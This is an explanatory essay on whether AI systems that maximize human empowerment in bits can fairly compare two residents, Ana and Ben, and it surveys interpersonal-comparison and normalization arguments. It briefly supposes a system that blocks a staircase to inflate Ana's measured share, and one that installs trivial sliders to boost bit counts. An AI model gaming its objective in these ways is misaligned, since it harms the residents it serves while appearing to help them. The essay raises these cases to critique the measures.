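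Robbins asked economists to state the assumption behind their comparisons between people, not to stop making them. They could say that if people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, then the transfer raises welfare. He thought the justification for that assumption was "more ethical than scientific". In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment from 1938, he described the practical implications of his disagreement with other economists as very slender. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the same comment, in which Robbins says that political calculations that don't treat people as equals are usually "morally revolting".

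Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparing utility between people. His example is a person with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. We make such judgments all the time, and Harsanyi thinks philosophers have exaggerated their difficulty. Following the economist Amartya Sen, he distinguishes comparisons of utility levels from comparisons of utility differences, which correspond respectively to the level comparisons and unit comparisons of bits introduced earlier.

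Harsanyi also shows that the two kinds of comparison are connected. Suppose that 3 bits and 4 bits each represent the same level of power for Ana as for Ben. If the step from 3 to 4 bits has a definite size for each of them separately, it must be the same gain for both. A designer who maximizes the minimum to avoid unit comparisons therefore has to treat bits as only a ranking, in which steps have no definite size.

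Harsanyi explains how comparisons between people are possible by writing a person's utility as V(A, R), where A is the person's resources and R is everything about their genes, education and experience that affects what they get out of those resources. Psychological laws determine V, so it is the same function for everyone. We know little about these laws, so we will often make mistakes when comparing people, especially those from very different backgrounds, but Harsanyi points out that such mistakes don't make the comparisons meaningless.

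Another defender, Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. As a unit for everyone, this increase works much like a resolution. A person who perceives finer differences might get more units from the same improvement, so we would again need a reason to count each unit equally.

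In his 1995 paper on the impossibility of such comparisons, the philosopher Daniel Hausman raised a problem that better psychology would not solve. He considered the view that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. Comparing two people on this view means comparing how high each is in their own ranking of possible situations. One could count the situations above and below, but Hausman saw no non-arbitrary way to divide up the possibilities, and the count depends on how that is done. Even if there were a non-arbitrary way, he argued, the count would depend on morally irrelevant facts, such as what each person happened to be able to imagine.

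According to Weintraub's reply to Hausman, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman held that the only way left to compare preferences is to give everyone's best situation a value of 1 and their worst a value of 0. Hausman considered this rule unfair, and he thought that a theory of well-being is untenable if it allows no ethically acceptable comparisons. Weintraub replies that Hausman fails to show that the zero-to-one rule is the only option. He adds that Hausman's standard for theories of well-being, if correct, could also be used against other plausible theories.

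### Which objections apply to empowerment

Robbins's worry about other minds does not apply to empowerment, because the modeler can find out whether Ana can lock the front door by watching her try, without knowing how it feels to her. If two modelers disagree about whether she can climb the stairs, they can settle it the same way Robbins's observers settle what A prefers.

However, watching Ana and Ben can't settle whether lamp colors belong among the tracked variables or whether half a degree counts as a difference. Harsanyi's defense doesn't help with this. A modeler who believes that Ana can't climb the stairs may be wrong about her, just as someone may be wrong about V, but there is no true bin width that a modeler who measures temperature in whole degrees could be wrong about. The modeler could base the resolution on facts about which differences Ana notices or cares about, but using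 those facts is also a decision.

Hausman's objection to counting applies with even more force to empowerment than to preferences. Counting was only one suggestion for how to compare people's preferences, whereas measuring empowerment in a deterministic world means counting outcomes. The count can also depend on facts, such as which bedroom has the better thermometer, that are as irrelevant as what someone could imagine.

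A modeler could record Ben's temperature in tenths of a degree and Ana's in whole degrees, much like the man who claimed that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction. No measurement would prove this choice wrong. We can rule it out by requiring the same resolution for both people, but our reason would be fairness.

Robbins's distinction between facts and obligations applies fully to empowerment. He argued that even if we could measure total satisfaction, showing that a policy raises it would not show that we ought to adopt the policy. Similarly, he argued that we shouldn't want an arrangement just because it gives people the greatest freedom of choice, since we may also care about other things. One of his examples was infectious disease, where a person who ignores sanitary rules can expose everyone else to an epidemic. Likewise, few people would object to an AI system that stops Ben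 from switching off the smoke alarm, even if it reduces his empowerment by one bit.

### Counting options as a theory of freedom

To get from distinguishable outcomes to freedom, we need a reason to think that more outcomes mean more freedom. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) provided one in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, and proved that three plausible axioms leave only one answer:

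- Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank against each other.

The proof builds up larger sets one option at a time. The sets {a} and {b} offer equal freedom, so {a, c} and {b, c} do too, because each adds the same option c. Likewise, {b, c} and {b, d} offer equal freedom, and therefore so do {a, c} and {b, d}. Repeating these steps shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom. Since {a, b} offers more freedom than {a}, adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} offers more than {a, c}, and so on for larger sets. Therefore, the only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one that orders sets by their number of options.

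In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks people in the same order, because log₂ N rises with N. This supports much less than an AI objective would require, because the theorem only yields an order. It doesn't establish whether going from 8 options to 16 is as large a gain in freedom as going from 32 to 64, so it doesn't support adding up bits. The theorem also concerns only one person's options, so to compare Ana with Ben, we must also assume that the same set of options would give both of them the same freedom.

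The axiom about adding an option is also open to objection, because it ignores how much the new option differs from the existing ones. Suppose Ana can get to work only by bus and Ben only on a red bicycle. Neither has a choice, so they are equally free. Now each of them gets a blue bicycle. According to the axiom, they are still equally free, although Ana can choose between cycling and taking the bus, while Ben can choose only the color of his bicycle. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting options a "naive principle".

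An even more basic problem is that options can be divided at will. The theorem takes the list of options as given, just as the capacity formula takes the channel as given. Splitting "leave the house" into "leave with the left foot first" and "leave with the right foot first" raises the count, and nothing in the axioms forbids this.

In *A Measure of Freedom*, the philosopher Ian Carter (1999) replies that it makes sense to say how free a person is overall. He identifies actions by where and when they take place, and constraints by which actions are physically possible together. Two nearly identical ways of leaving the house then add only slightly more freedom than one, because they occupy almost the same region of space and time. On this view, dividing an option more finely does not make a person freer.

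Carter also explains why we might want such a measure. He thinks freedom has value beyond that of the particular things a person is free to do. Weighting each option by how good it is would leave out this additional value.

Even with physical units, the number of bits still depends on the model's resolution. Suppose Ana can place one chair in each of two rooms, each with 4 square meters of floor, and Ben can place one chair in a hall of 64 square meters. If the model divides the floors into squares one meter wide, Ana has 4 × 4 = 16 possible arrangements and Ben has 64.

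| Width of squares | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 meter | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| 1/2 meter | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| 1/4 meter | 12 bits | 10 bits |

Both lists of outcomes are purely physical and use the same unit, but the ranking still reverses because Ana's two chairs can be combined. Adding up the floor areas instead would avoid this, giving Ana 8 square meters and Ben 64 at every resolution, but the total would no longer be a channel capacity.

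The physical size of an action is also a poor guide to its importance. Ben can send someone his life savings by moving his finger a centimeter to tap his phone. Pushing a sofa across the room involves far more movement but changes his life much less.

A comparison of people's power should also consider what each person can do to others. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, distinguishes "power to" do things from "power over" other people. He thinks it is generally good to increase people's power to do harmless things, as long as that power is fairly distributed. For power over others, he asks how strongly it affects them, how much of their lives it covers and how many people are subject to it. A count of bits doesn't measure any of these. For example, Ben gets one bit from a switch that turns off Ana's reading lamp, and also one bit from a switch that turns off her breathing machine.

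### Capabilities and incomplete rankings

Sen's capability approach looks at what people can do and be, such as getting enough to eat, moving around or taking part in social life, rather than what they own, because people differ in what they can do with the same things. If two people own identical bicycles but one can't ride, only the other can use theirs to get around. The approach also doesn't count every ability equally. Sen is interested in the things that people value and have reason to value (Foster, 2010, *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*).

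Foster compares measures of freedom that suit different levels of knowledge about what a person wants. If we know nothing, the safest rule is set inclusion, which says that one person has more freedom than another only if they have all the other person's options and at least one more. This rule leaves most pairs of people unranked. Pattanaik and Xu's axioms rank every pair by the number of options each person has, but Foster considers this count profoundly arbitrary. If we know exactly what the person wants, we can judge a set by its best option, but then the options the person doesn't choose add nothing to the measure.

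Foster's third case is a person who may turn out to have any of several preferences. One set of options then offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every one of them. Suppose Ana can choose between the bus and a blue bicycle, while Ben can choose among bicycles in blue, red, green and black. Counting options puts Ben ahead by 4 to 2. But if a person is sometimes tired and prefers the bus, and sometimes wants exercise and doesn't care about the color, Ana's set is never worse and sometimes better. If the person might also badly want a red bicycle, neither set is always at least as good, and the rule doesn't rank them.

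The more preferences we consider possible, the closer this rule comes to set inclusion, and the more pairs it leaves unranked. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed completing the ranking by giving each preference a probability and averaging. Foster notes that if every logically possible ordering of the options is equally likely, averaging can give the same ranking as counting the options. On this account, counting makes an assumption about what people want, because it treats a strong desire for a black bicycle over a blue one as no less likely than a desire for the bus over any bicycle.

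Sen is willing to leave some pairs unranked, and his own rule generally ranks fewer pairs than the one Foster describes. Combining different abilities into one number requires deciding how much each matters, and Sen treats this as a value judgment that people should make openly. For example, the Human Development Index, to which he contributed, combines health, education and income. Its formula is public, so anyone who thinks it gives too much weight to income can object.

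### Do more bits serve a person better?

Even if bits don't measure freedom, they might still be a good estimate of how useful a person's options are when we don't know what the person wants. The theorem by Ji and colleagues, mentioned earlier, guarantees that a person who learns the rewards and then picks the best skill gets, on average, at least about a third of a unit of reward per bit. The proof uses the distance between each skill's outcome probabilities and the average over all skills. When these distances are large, choosing the right skill brings a large reward. The distances must be large if a person has many bits, so many bits guarantee a large reward. But the distances can also be large when a person has few bits, so having few bits doesn't mean that the person's options are of little use.

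The theorem assumes that the rewards are independent and average zero. In its simplest version, their variance equals the number of states, which makes the result depend less on how finely the modeler divides the world. If a modeler splits every state into two halves and the person lands in either half at random, the typical size of the person's average reward stays the same. With a fixed variance, it would shrink, because the person would be averaging over two independent rewards.

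Suppose instead that the value of each outcome, for both Ana and Ben, comes from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of Ana's 8 outcomes is then worth 1.42 and the best of Ben's 32 is worth 2.07.

| Reliable outcomes | Empowerment | Average value of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (Ana) | 3 bits | 1.42 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 1.77 |
| 32 (Ben) | 5 bits | 2.07 |
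| 64 | 6 bits | 2.34 |

More bits mean a better outcome here for both Ana and Ben, but another bit is worth about a quarter more to Ana (0.34) than to Ben (0.27).

Bits would be proportional to usefulness if each two-way feature mattered independently and equally. For example, if an outcome's value is the sum of independent parts, one per feature, and each part follows the same distribution as before, every feature adds 0.56. Ana then gets 1.69 and Ben 2.82, and another bit is worth the same to both. A modeler would need evidence that people's lives divide up like this.

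Both calculations also assume that Ana and Ben care equally strongly about outcomes, which is the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction that Robbins wanted economists to state openly. If Ana cares twice as strongly, all her values double, so testing whether bits are equally useful to two people again raises the problem of comparing their utility.

If outcomes are unreliable, the person with fewer bits can even have the more useful options. Ji and colleagues compare a person who can reliably reach either of two states with one who can aim for any of three and hits the intended one 77% of the time. When the second person misses, they are equally likely to end up in either of the other two states. The first person has 1 bit and the second has 0.57, but the second gets more from their options on average when rewards are scaled as in the theorem.

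This particular reversal depends on how the rewards are scaled. The second person's rewards vary more because that person has three states instead of two. If both people's rewards are scaled to a variance of 1, the reliable pair is slightly better. But the reversal returns if the three options work 80% of the time.

| Options | Empowerment | Average reward, variance equal to the number of states | Average reward, variance of 1 |
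|---|---|---|---|
| Two, always reliable | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Three, 77% reliable | 0.57 bits | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Three, 80% reliable | 0.66 bits | 1.03 | 0.59 |

Suppose Ben has a voice control with three commands that works 80% of the time. An assistant could replace it with a panel of two buttons that always work. The replacement would raise his empowerment by 0.34 bits but leave him slightly worse off on average.

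The guarantee weakens if people care about some differences more than others. Ji and colleagues show that it shrinks in proportion to the square root of the smallest variance in any direction, where a direction is any way in which rewards can differ between states. If Ana cares only a tenth as strongly about one kind of difference as about the rest, the guarantee falls to a tenth of its original size, even though her options may still be very useful to her.

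In the worst case, the bits are worth nothing, as in the earlier example of Ben's hallway light and bad back. This happens when the reward varies only in ways that the choice of skill does not affect. For instance, the rewards of all the states a person can choose between might rise and fall together.

### Whether to compare Ana and Ben at all

A skeptic could conclude that nobody should compare Ana's and Ben's empowerment in bits. Observation can establish what each of them can do, but not how to count it. Using the same standard for both doesn't settle how to count, because a coarse resolution can favor Ben and a fine one can favor Ana. An AI system that maximizes the sum of their bits would then be acting on its designer's preferences, even though the sum looks like a measurement.

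Some comparisons still hold despite this objection, such as the earlier case in which Ana controls everything Ben controls and more. A system that refuses to compare people also still has to choose between them. If the heating fails in both bedrooms and the technician has time to repair only one, someone has to wait. The skeptic can reply that people often settle such cases by taking turns, tossing a coin or asking for consent. For many decisions in a shared house, these methods are probably better than maximizing bits. But taking turns requires deciding what counts as a turn, since an hour of help may be worth far more to one person than to the other.

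A defender of a common physical standard would say that all measurement rests on conventions. People invented the kilogram, but a refrigerator is still heavier than a kettle. Engineers could publish a standard household model that specifies the time period, the tracked variables and the resolution. Anyone who applied it to the same house would get the same numbers, and a modeler could no longer favor Ben by describing him in more detail. The defender could also borrow Weintraub's reply to Hausman. If we rejected every measure that involves a debatable choice, we would have to reject most alternatives to empowerment too.

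But changing the resolution can put Ana ahead of Ben, whereas switching from kilograms to pounds never makes the kettle heavier than the refrigerator. A standard for empowerment would be more like a price index. Statisticians have to choose a basket of goods, and the choice can change which of two cities is more expensive. Price indexes are still useful, but the basket has to suit the purpose. The defender might follow Carter and say that the purpose is to keep people's options open, because nobody knows what Ana will want in ten years. This is a good reason to value a wide range of options, but it doesn't show that every distinguishable outcome should count equally. We can usually guess some of what Ana will want. She is much more likely to want to leave the house than to want a particular shade of hallway light.

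Others would treat the comparison as an open value judgment. They would say, in the form Robbins recommended, that if these abilities count equally at this resolution, then Ben has more power than Ana. The residents could then challenge that condition. They might decide that being able to lock one's bedroom matters more than any number of lamp colors, or that power over another resident shouldn't count at all. Evidence about what people can do and a shared way of measuring it would still matter.

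This approach also has weaknesses. Ben may be better at arguing than Ana. Ana may have become used to having little control and ask for less than she should. Nobody may think to ask the visitor with the walking frame. The AI system also can't call a meeting each time two people want different temperatures. The residents can deal with some of these problems by agreeing on a standard in advance, reviewing it regularly and appointing someone to speak for visitors. A standard written by engineers can also leave people out, because the engineers have to decide what counts, and the residents may never hear what they decided.

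Openly treating the comparison as a value judgment seems the most defensible approach. The system can still use a physical standard where facts are in dispute, and the approach is consistent with the skeptic's point that facts alone don't determine what to count. Bits then play a smaller role. If the residents agree that locking a bedroom door matters more than choosing a lamp color, the system has to follow that judgment even when the lamp offers more bits. Where they can't agree, it should not treat either Ana or Ben as having more power, and it can fall back on having them take turns.

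## Putting people on a common scale

Agreeing on what matters takes time, so designers often try to make people's numbers comparable by rescaling them. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that if an agent adds up the verdicts of several moral theories without rescaling them, a theory measured in "micro-utils" gets far more weight than one measured in "utils". The choice of channel can similarly distort Ana's and Ben's numbers, even though both are in bits.

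### One template for everyone

The simplest repair is to use the same list of actions, tracked variables, resolution and horizon for everyone. Person i's empowerment is then

Cᵢ = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), calculated from pᵢ(s′|a)

where only the probabilities pᵢ differ between people. This prevents a modeler from describing Ben in detail and Ana in outline. Salge and colleagues say that even an agent whose body changes completely still has a comparable empowerment value, and that the formalism keeps the same structure apart from "minor niche-dependent parameters". A template fixes those parameters, which are anything but minor when comparing people.

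Suppose Ana's three features in the base model are the front door, the kitchen light and the blinds. Ben's five are the front door, the kitchen light, the heating, the garage door and the music. The modeler combines the lists into a template of six features, checks both people against it and finds that Ana can also set the heating and the garage door. Ana and Ben now have 5 bits each, so Ben's lead came only from how the modeler had described the two people.

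But a template that has the same form for everyone can still miss what some people control. If Ana also runs a greenhouse with 8 settings, leaving it out lowers her measured empowerment by 3 bits but doesn't change Ben's, because he never goes there. A template with only the features they both control would be worse, because it would give them 4 bits each no matter how much else either of them controlled.

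A long list of actions is safer than a long list of variables. Commands that do nothing for Ben duplicate inaction, so including commands for Ana's eye-tracking device in the template leaves his capacity the same, but adding a variable can change who is ahead. A template also doesn't determine the resolution. In the example with three quantities for Ana and two for Ben, Ana overtook Ben as the bins got smaller, even though the bins were the same width for both.

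### Shares of a maximum

Another approach is to divide each person's bits by the most that person could have:

share = C / C_max

The idea is to ask how much of their own potential people have. The zero-to-one rule that Hausman considered also subtracts the person's minimum:

(C − C_min) / (C_max − C_min)

If the minimum is zero bits, the two formulas agree.

Suppose that, with bins one unit wide, Ana has 3 of a possible 6 bits and Ben has 5 of a possible 10, so each has 0.5 of their maximum. If Ana controls the same three quantities now as at her maximum, and Ben the same two, then halving the bin width k times changes Ana's share to (3 + 3k)/(6 + 3k) and Ben's to (5 + 2k)/(10 + 2k).

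| Halvings (k) | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 11/16 = 0.69 |
| 10 | 33/36 = 0.92 | 25/30 = 0.83 |
| 100 | 303/306 = 0.99 | 205/210 = 0.98 |

A finer resolution first turns the tie into a lead for Ana and then drives both shares toward 1, so everyone seems to have nearly all the empowerment they could have. The zero-to-one rule avoids this only if the person controls the same number of quantities at the minimum as at the maximum, because then the added bits cancel and the shares don't change. This condition usually fails, because people in the worst situations lose control of some quantities altogether.

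Each person's maximum also sets how much their bits count. One more bit adds 1/6 to Ana's share and 1/10 to Ben's, so her bits count 1.67 times as much as his in a sum of shares. If the modeler decides that a disability limits Ana to 4 bits, her bits count 2.5 times as much as Ben's. However, this low estimate of what Ana could ever do also raises her share to 0.75, so a rule that helps the person with the smallest share would now help Ben instead of her.

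If the system keeps recalculating the maximum, it can raise Ana's share by removing her opportunities. Suppose she has 3 bits and a stairlift would let her reach 6, but the system blocks the staircase so that nobody can install one. Her maximum falls to 4 bits, so her share rises from 0.5 to 0.75 although she still has 3 bits. The designer therefore has to fix the maximum in advance, which means deciding which improvements count as possible.

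Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reject the zero-to-one rule because it depends only on the extremes. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both theories are given the same range, a lie under the absolute theory is as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the utilitarian one. Sophie should then refuse to lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. Similarly, one far-fetched situation in which Ben has 20 bits would halve the weight of his bits in every ordinary decision.

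One advantage of the zero-to-one rule is that listing a situation twice cannot change the result, because the rule uses only the maximum and minimum. The forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls this property "cloning indifference". Rules based on averages lack it if every item on the list counts equally.

### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to scale values so that their variance is the same for everyone. For bits, this means

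z = (C − μ) / σ

where μ is the average of a person's bits over some set of situations and σ is their standard deviation. Their paper concentrates on moral theories, but they think the arguments also bear on comparisons between people.

They aim to give every theory an "equal say". A theory that values all options equally has no influence on a decision, so they measure a theory's say by how far its values are from the nearest set of equal values. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories have an equal say when their variances are equal. Other distance measures lead to other rules, including the zero-to-one rule. They also consider equalizing how much a small increase in confidence in each theory would improve decisions by that theory's own standard. This also leads to equal variance under several assumptions about what the decision-maker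 does not know.

For Ana and Ben, the rule removes some of the distortions described earlier. Multiplying all of Ben's bits by a personal discount factor changes nothing, because σ shrinks by the same factor. Finer bins also change nothing, as long as each person controls the same number of quantities in every situation in the set.

The result depends heavily on that set. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a method narrow if it uses only the options in the current decision. In the earlier example, the system can add either 3 bits for Ana or 2 for Ben. Ana has 6 bits under one option and 3 under the other, so her standard deviation is 1.5. Ben has 5 or 7, so his is 1. Under a narrow method, both gains are therefore worth 2 standard deviations, and the system is indifferent. It would also be indifferent between adding 10 bits for Ana and a hundredth of a bit for Ben.

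Adding an option that nobody would choose can break the tie. Suppose the system could also cut the power to Ana's equipment, leaving her with 0 bits and Ben with 5. Ana's standard deviation rises to 2.45, so her gain of 3 bits is now worth only 1.22 standard deviations. Ben's gain is worth 2.12, so the system helps Ben. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator on the project, notes that no rule of this general kind can avoid such effects, or avoid rewarding people who lie about their values, unless one party always gets its way. It says of the search for a principled rule that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

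Narrow methods can also produce choices that form a cycle. With two options, each person's favorite gets the same lead, so the decision becomes a majority vote. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example with three theories, which also works with three residents and three possible repairs, A, B and C. One resident gains most from C, then B, then A. Another gains most from A, then C, then B, and the last from B, then A, then C. Choosing between two repairs at a time, the system would pick B over A, C over B, and A over C.

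They therefore prefer a broad method, which uses all the situations that might arise, weighted by how likely they seemed before any evidence came in. If the probabilities changed as the decision-maker learned more, people's weights would change too. For several people, the method needs one set of probabilities for everyone, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that combining people's preferences under uncertainty requires this anyway. In the house, the modeler would have to supply those probabilities.

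These probabilities can disadvantage vulnerable people. Suppose that on ordinary days Ana has either 2 or 4 bits of empowerment and Ben has either 3 or 7, with each value equally likely. During a power cut, Ana's equipment fails and she has 0 bits, while Ben has 5.

| Share of time with a power cut | Ana's standard deviation | Ben's standard deviation | Weight of Ana's bits relative to Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
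| 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1.31 | 1.90 | 1.45 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 1.79 | 1.20 |

The more often Ana risks losing everything, the less each of her bits counts, including those a backup battery would protect. Someone whose empowerment hardly ever changes would instead get an enormous weight for tiny improvements.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open what equal variance achieves. It might reveal how values really compare, set fair weights even if the real comparison is different, or provide a common scale where no real comparison exists. The first is hard to defend for bits, because how much Ana's bits vary is no evidence of how much a standard deviation matters to her. The case for equal variance then has to rest on fairness, and the power-cut example counts against its being fair.

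### Changes from a reference policy

A designer could also ignore how many bits people have and look only at what the system changes:

gain = C under the system's policy − C under a reference policy

The reference might be a system that does nothing, or one that acts at random, as in the Disempower-Grid comparisons. This formula fits the idea that the system is responsible for its own effects, not for everything Ana and Ben already control.

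Doubling all of Ana's ranges adds 3 bits at every resolution, and doubling all of Ben's adds 2, so resolution cancels out of the gains as long as the number of controlled dimensions stays the same. An equal-weight sum leads to the same choices with gains as with totals, but Heitzig and Potham's rule does not. With gains, the rule favors helping Ana at every resolution, whereas with totals it switched to Ben after three halvings.

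The drawback is that the rule no longer protects a person's last bit. Taking one bit from someone who has only one counts the same as taking one from someone who has 20.

The cancellation also fails when the system adds or removes a dimension. Suppose the system could give Ana a slider for the brightness of a hallway lamp, with a range of one unit. With bins one unit wide, the slider has a single position and adds 0 bits. After we halve the bin width k times, the slider has 2ᵏ positions and adds k bits.

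| Halvings (k) | Doubling all of Ana's ranges | Doubling all of Ben's ranges | Adding the slider for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 3 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 10 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 10 bits |

With fine enough bins, the system would install trivial sliders all over the house before it improved anything that Ana or Ben already controls.

The choice of reference can also turn a loss into a gain. Suppose Ana would have 3 bits if the system did nothing, 2 if it acted at random, and 2.5 under the proposed policy. She loses half a bit relative to the first reference but gains half a bit relative to the second. A reference based on the current situation also protects whatever people have, however they got it, so if Ben has taken Ana's key, making him return it counts as a loss for him.

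### Counting similar outcomes as partly the same

The slider causes trouble because the model treats two nearly identical brightness levels as no more alike than a locked door and an open one. Ecologists have a similar problem. In *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, Leinster and Meckes (2015) point out that a meadow with ten very different plants seems more diverse than one with ten species of grass. They use a measure proposed by Leinster and Cobbold, which gives every pair of species a similarity score from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

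Applied to outcomes, one version of the measure is

D = 2^(−Σ pᵢ log₂ (Zp)ᵢ), where (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between outcomes i and j. The term (Zp)ᵢ is the average similarity between outcome i and an outcome drawn at random, so it measures how typical outcome i is. D is an effective number of completely different outcomes. If no two outcomes have anything in common, log₂ D is the ordinary entropy.

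In a deterministic world, empowerment is the highest entropy that a person can give the outcome, so the natural replacement is the logarithm of the highest D. Other versions of the measure give more or less importance to rare species, but Leinster and Meckes prove that the highest D is the same for all of them, so the modeler doesn't need to choose a version.

Plain counting gave 4 bits for the earlier bedroom door with one locked and 15 open positions. Suppose that any two open positions have a similarity of 0.9, and that the locked position has a similarity of 0 to each open one. The highest D is then 1 + 15/(1 + 14 × 0.9) = 2.10, or 1.07 bits. Splitting "open" into 15 positions now adds only 0.07 bits. Losing the lock reduces the person's empowerment from 1.07 bits to 0.14, whereas under plain counting it reduced it only from 4 bits to 3.91.

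For continuous quantities, the modeler can calculate similarity from distance. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives the formula e^(−ud), where d is the distance between two outcomes and u is a scaling factor. At u = 1, two settings one unit apart have a similarity of 0.37. For a quantity with range R, the highest possible D approaches 1 + uR/2 as the bins shrink. If the total distance between two outcomes is the sum of their distances in each quantity, the values of D for independent quantities multiply.

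| Halvings (k) | Ana, plain count | Ben, plain count | Ana, similarity at u = 1 | Ben, similarity at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 bits | 5 bits | 1.64 bits | 3.34 bits |
| 3 | 12 bits | 11 bits | 2.86 bits | 3.86 bits |
| 10 | 33 bits | 25 bits | 3.00 bits | 3.91 bits |

The numbers now converge, and Ben stays ahead. The hallway slider can add at most log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. But the result depends on u, because with extremely fine bins, Ana's D is (1 + u)³ and Ben's is (1 + 2u)(1 + 4u).

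| Scaling factor u | Ana | Ben | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 bits | 3.91 bits | Ben |
| 4 | 6.97 bits | 7.26 bits | Ben |
| 10 | 10.38 bits | 9.75 bits | Ana |

Ana overtakes Ben when u reaches about 5.5. Instead of choosing a bin width, the modeler now has to decide how quickly two settings stop being alike, and that decision again determines who has more empowerment.

*Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book on the mathematics of diversity measures, offers several ways to score how similar two species are, including counting the traits they share or both lack and using a crude classification. Leinster and Meckes say that anyone who places high value on a distinction between two species "must build it into the model" by giving them a low similarity.

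In *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference*, Miller (2026) works out what has to happen to the scores when the description changes. If a modeler splits an outcome into parts that are identical for the purpose at hand, and gives those parts a similarity of 1, the entropy stays the same. Changing the scale also leaves the entropy the same if each pair of outcomes keeps its similarity. But someone still has to choose the original similarities. In the earlier income example, Ben's range is wider if similarity depends on the difference in euros, while Ana's is wider if it depends on the percentage difference.

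Similarity scores can also give a useful option no value. Suppose Ana's heating has low, medium and high settings, and the modeler gives medium a similarity of 1 to both of the others, but gives low and high a similarity of 0 to each other. The highest possible D is 2, which Ana reaches by using only low and high. Removing the medium setting would therefore not change the highest D, even if medium is the only setting she ever uses.

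Noise creates another difficulty. A natural version of realized empowerment would take the similarity-sensitive entropy before the action is known and subtract the average entropy after it is known. Miller shows that this difference can be negative for some similarity scores, so a person's measured influence could fall below zero. The difference is never negative if the scores only sort outcomes into groups of identical ones, or if they follow e^(−d), where d is the distance between outcomes on a single quantity.

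### Scaling rewards by a reference distribution

Ji and colleagues protect from refinement a different measure, the average reward from choosing the best skill. They do this by scaling the variance of the rewards. In the simplest version, the variance equals the number of states. In general, the variance in state s is 1/b(s), where b is a reference distribution, meaning positive weights on the states that add up to 1.

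They illustrate this with two states, each with a weight of ½ and therefore a reward variance of 2. A skill that leads to the states with probabilities p₁ and p₂ has an average reward with variance 2p₁² + 2p₂². Now split each state into two equal halves. Each half has a weight of ¼ and a reward variance of 4. If every skill's probabilities also split evenly, the variance of its average reward is

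4 × [2(p₁/2)² + 2(p₂/2)²] = 2p₁² + 2p₂²

which is the same as before.

This works because the person cannot choose between the halves. But capacity does not change in that case either, so the method doesn't solve the problem of fine control. If Ana can reliably choose either of the two original states, the best one is worth 0.80 on average. If she can also choose between the halves, the value rises to 2.06, even if the halves are nearly identical shades of hallway light.

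The modeler also has to choose b, the weights on the outcomes. Suppose a model has four outcomes. Ana can choose whether a bedroom door is locked or unlocked, and Ben can choose whether a lamp is blue or green, so each has one bit of empowerment. If every outcome has a weight of ¼, each person's choice is worth 1.13 on average. If the modeler instead gives each door outcome a weight of 0.1 and each lamp outcome 0.4, Ana's choice is worth 1.78 on average and Ben's 0.89.

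Keeping the weights equal isn't neutral. Suppose the modeler splits each lamp color into two shades that Ben can't choose between, then gives all six outcomes a weight of 1/6. Ana's choice is now worth 1.38 and Ben's 0.98, although neither of them can do anything new. To keep both values at 1.13, the modeler has to divide each color's original weight of ¼ between its two shades. The modeler must therefore choose the reference distribution before splitting any outcomes, and needs a reason for choosing it other than that its weights are equal.

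## Counting attainable goals instead of measuring influence

The repairs described so far keep the idea that power is influence over outcomes and adjust how to count the outcomes. Heitzig and Potham instead count the goals a person could attain. If no goal on their list involves the color of the hallway light, Ben's ability to choose among 1,024 colors adds nothing to his power.

### From one goal to a number of bits

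In Heitzig and Potham's model, a goal is the set of all states of the world in which the person would have what they want. The goal "the front door is locked" contains every state with a locked front door, whether or not the heating is on. The AI system takes a list of goals that Ana might have and works out how likely she would be to attain each one if she pursued it, without guessing which goal she actually has.

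The result is her capability C for that goal, which is her probability of success, reduced for each step of delay. C is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if she can no longer attain it. Otherwise, it is the average C over the possible next states, multiplied by a discount factor γ. Suppose Ana wants to open a jammed window. Each attempt works 80% of the time, she has time for two attempts, and γ is 0.95. Before the second attempt, C is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Before the first, it is 0.95 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.76) = 0.90.

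A person's power I combines the capabilities for all the goals g on the list:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The parameter ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favors goals a person can reach reliably. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, two goals the person is certain to reach give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms, which narrow it down step by step:

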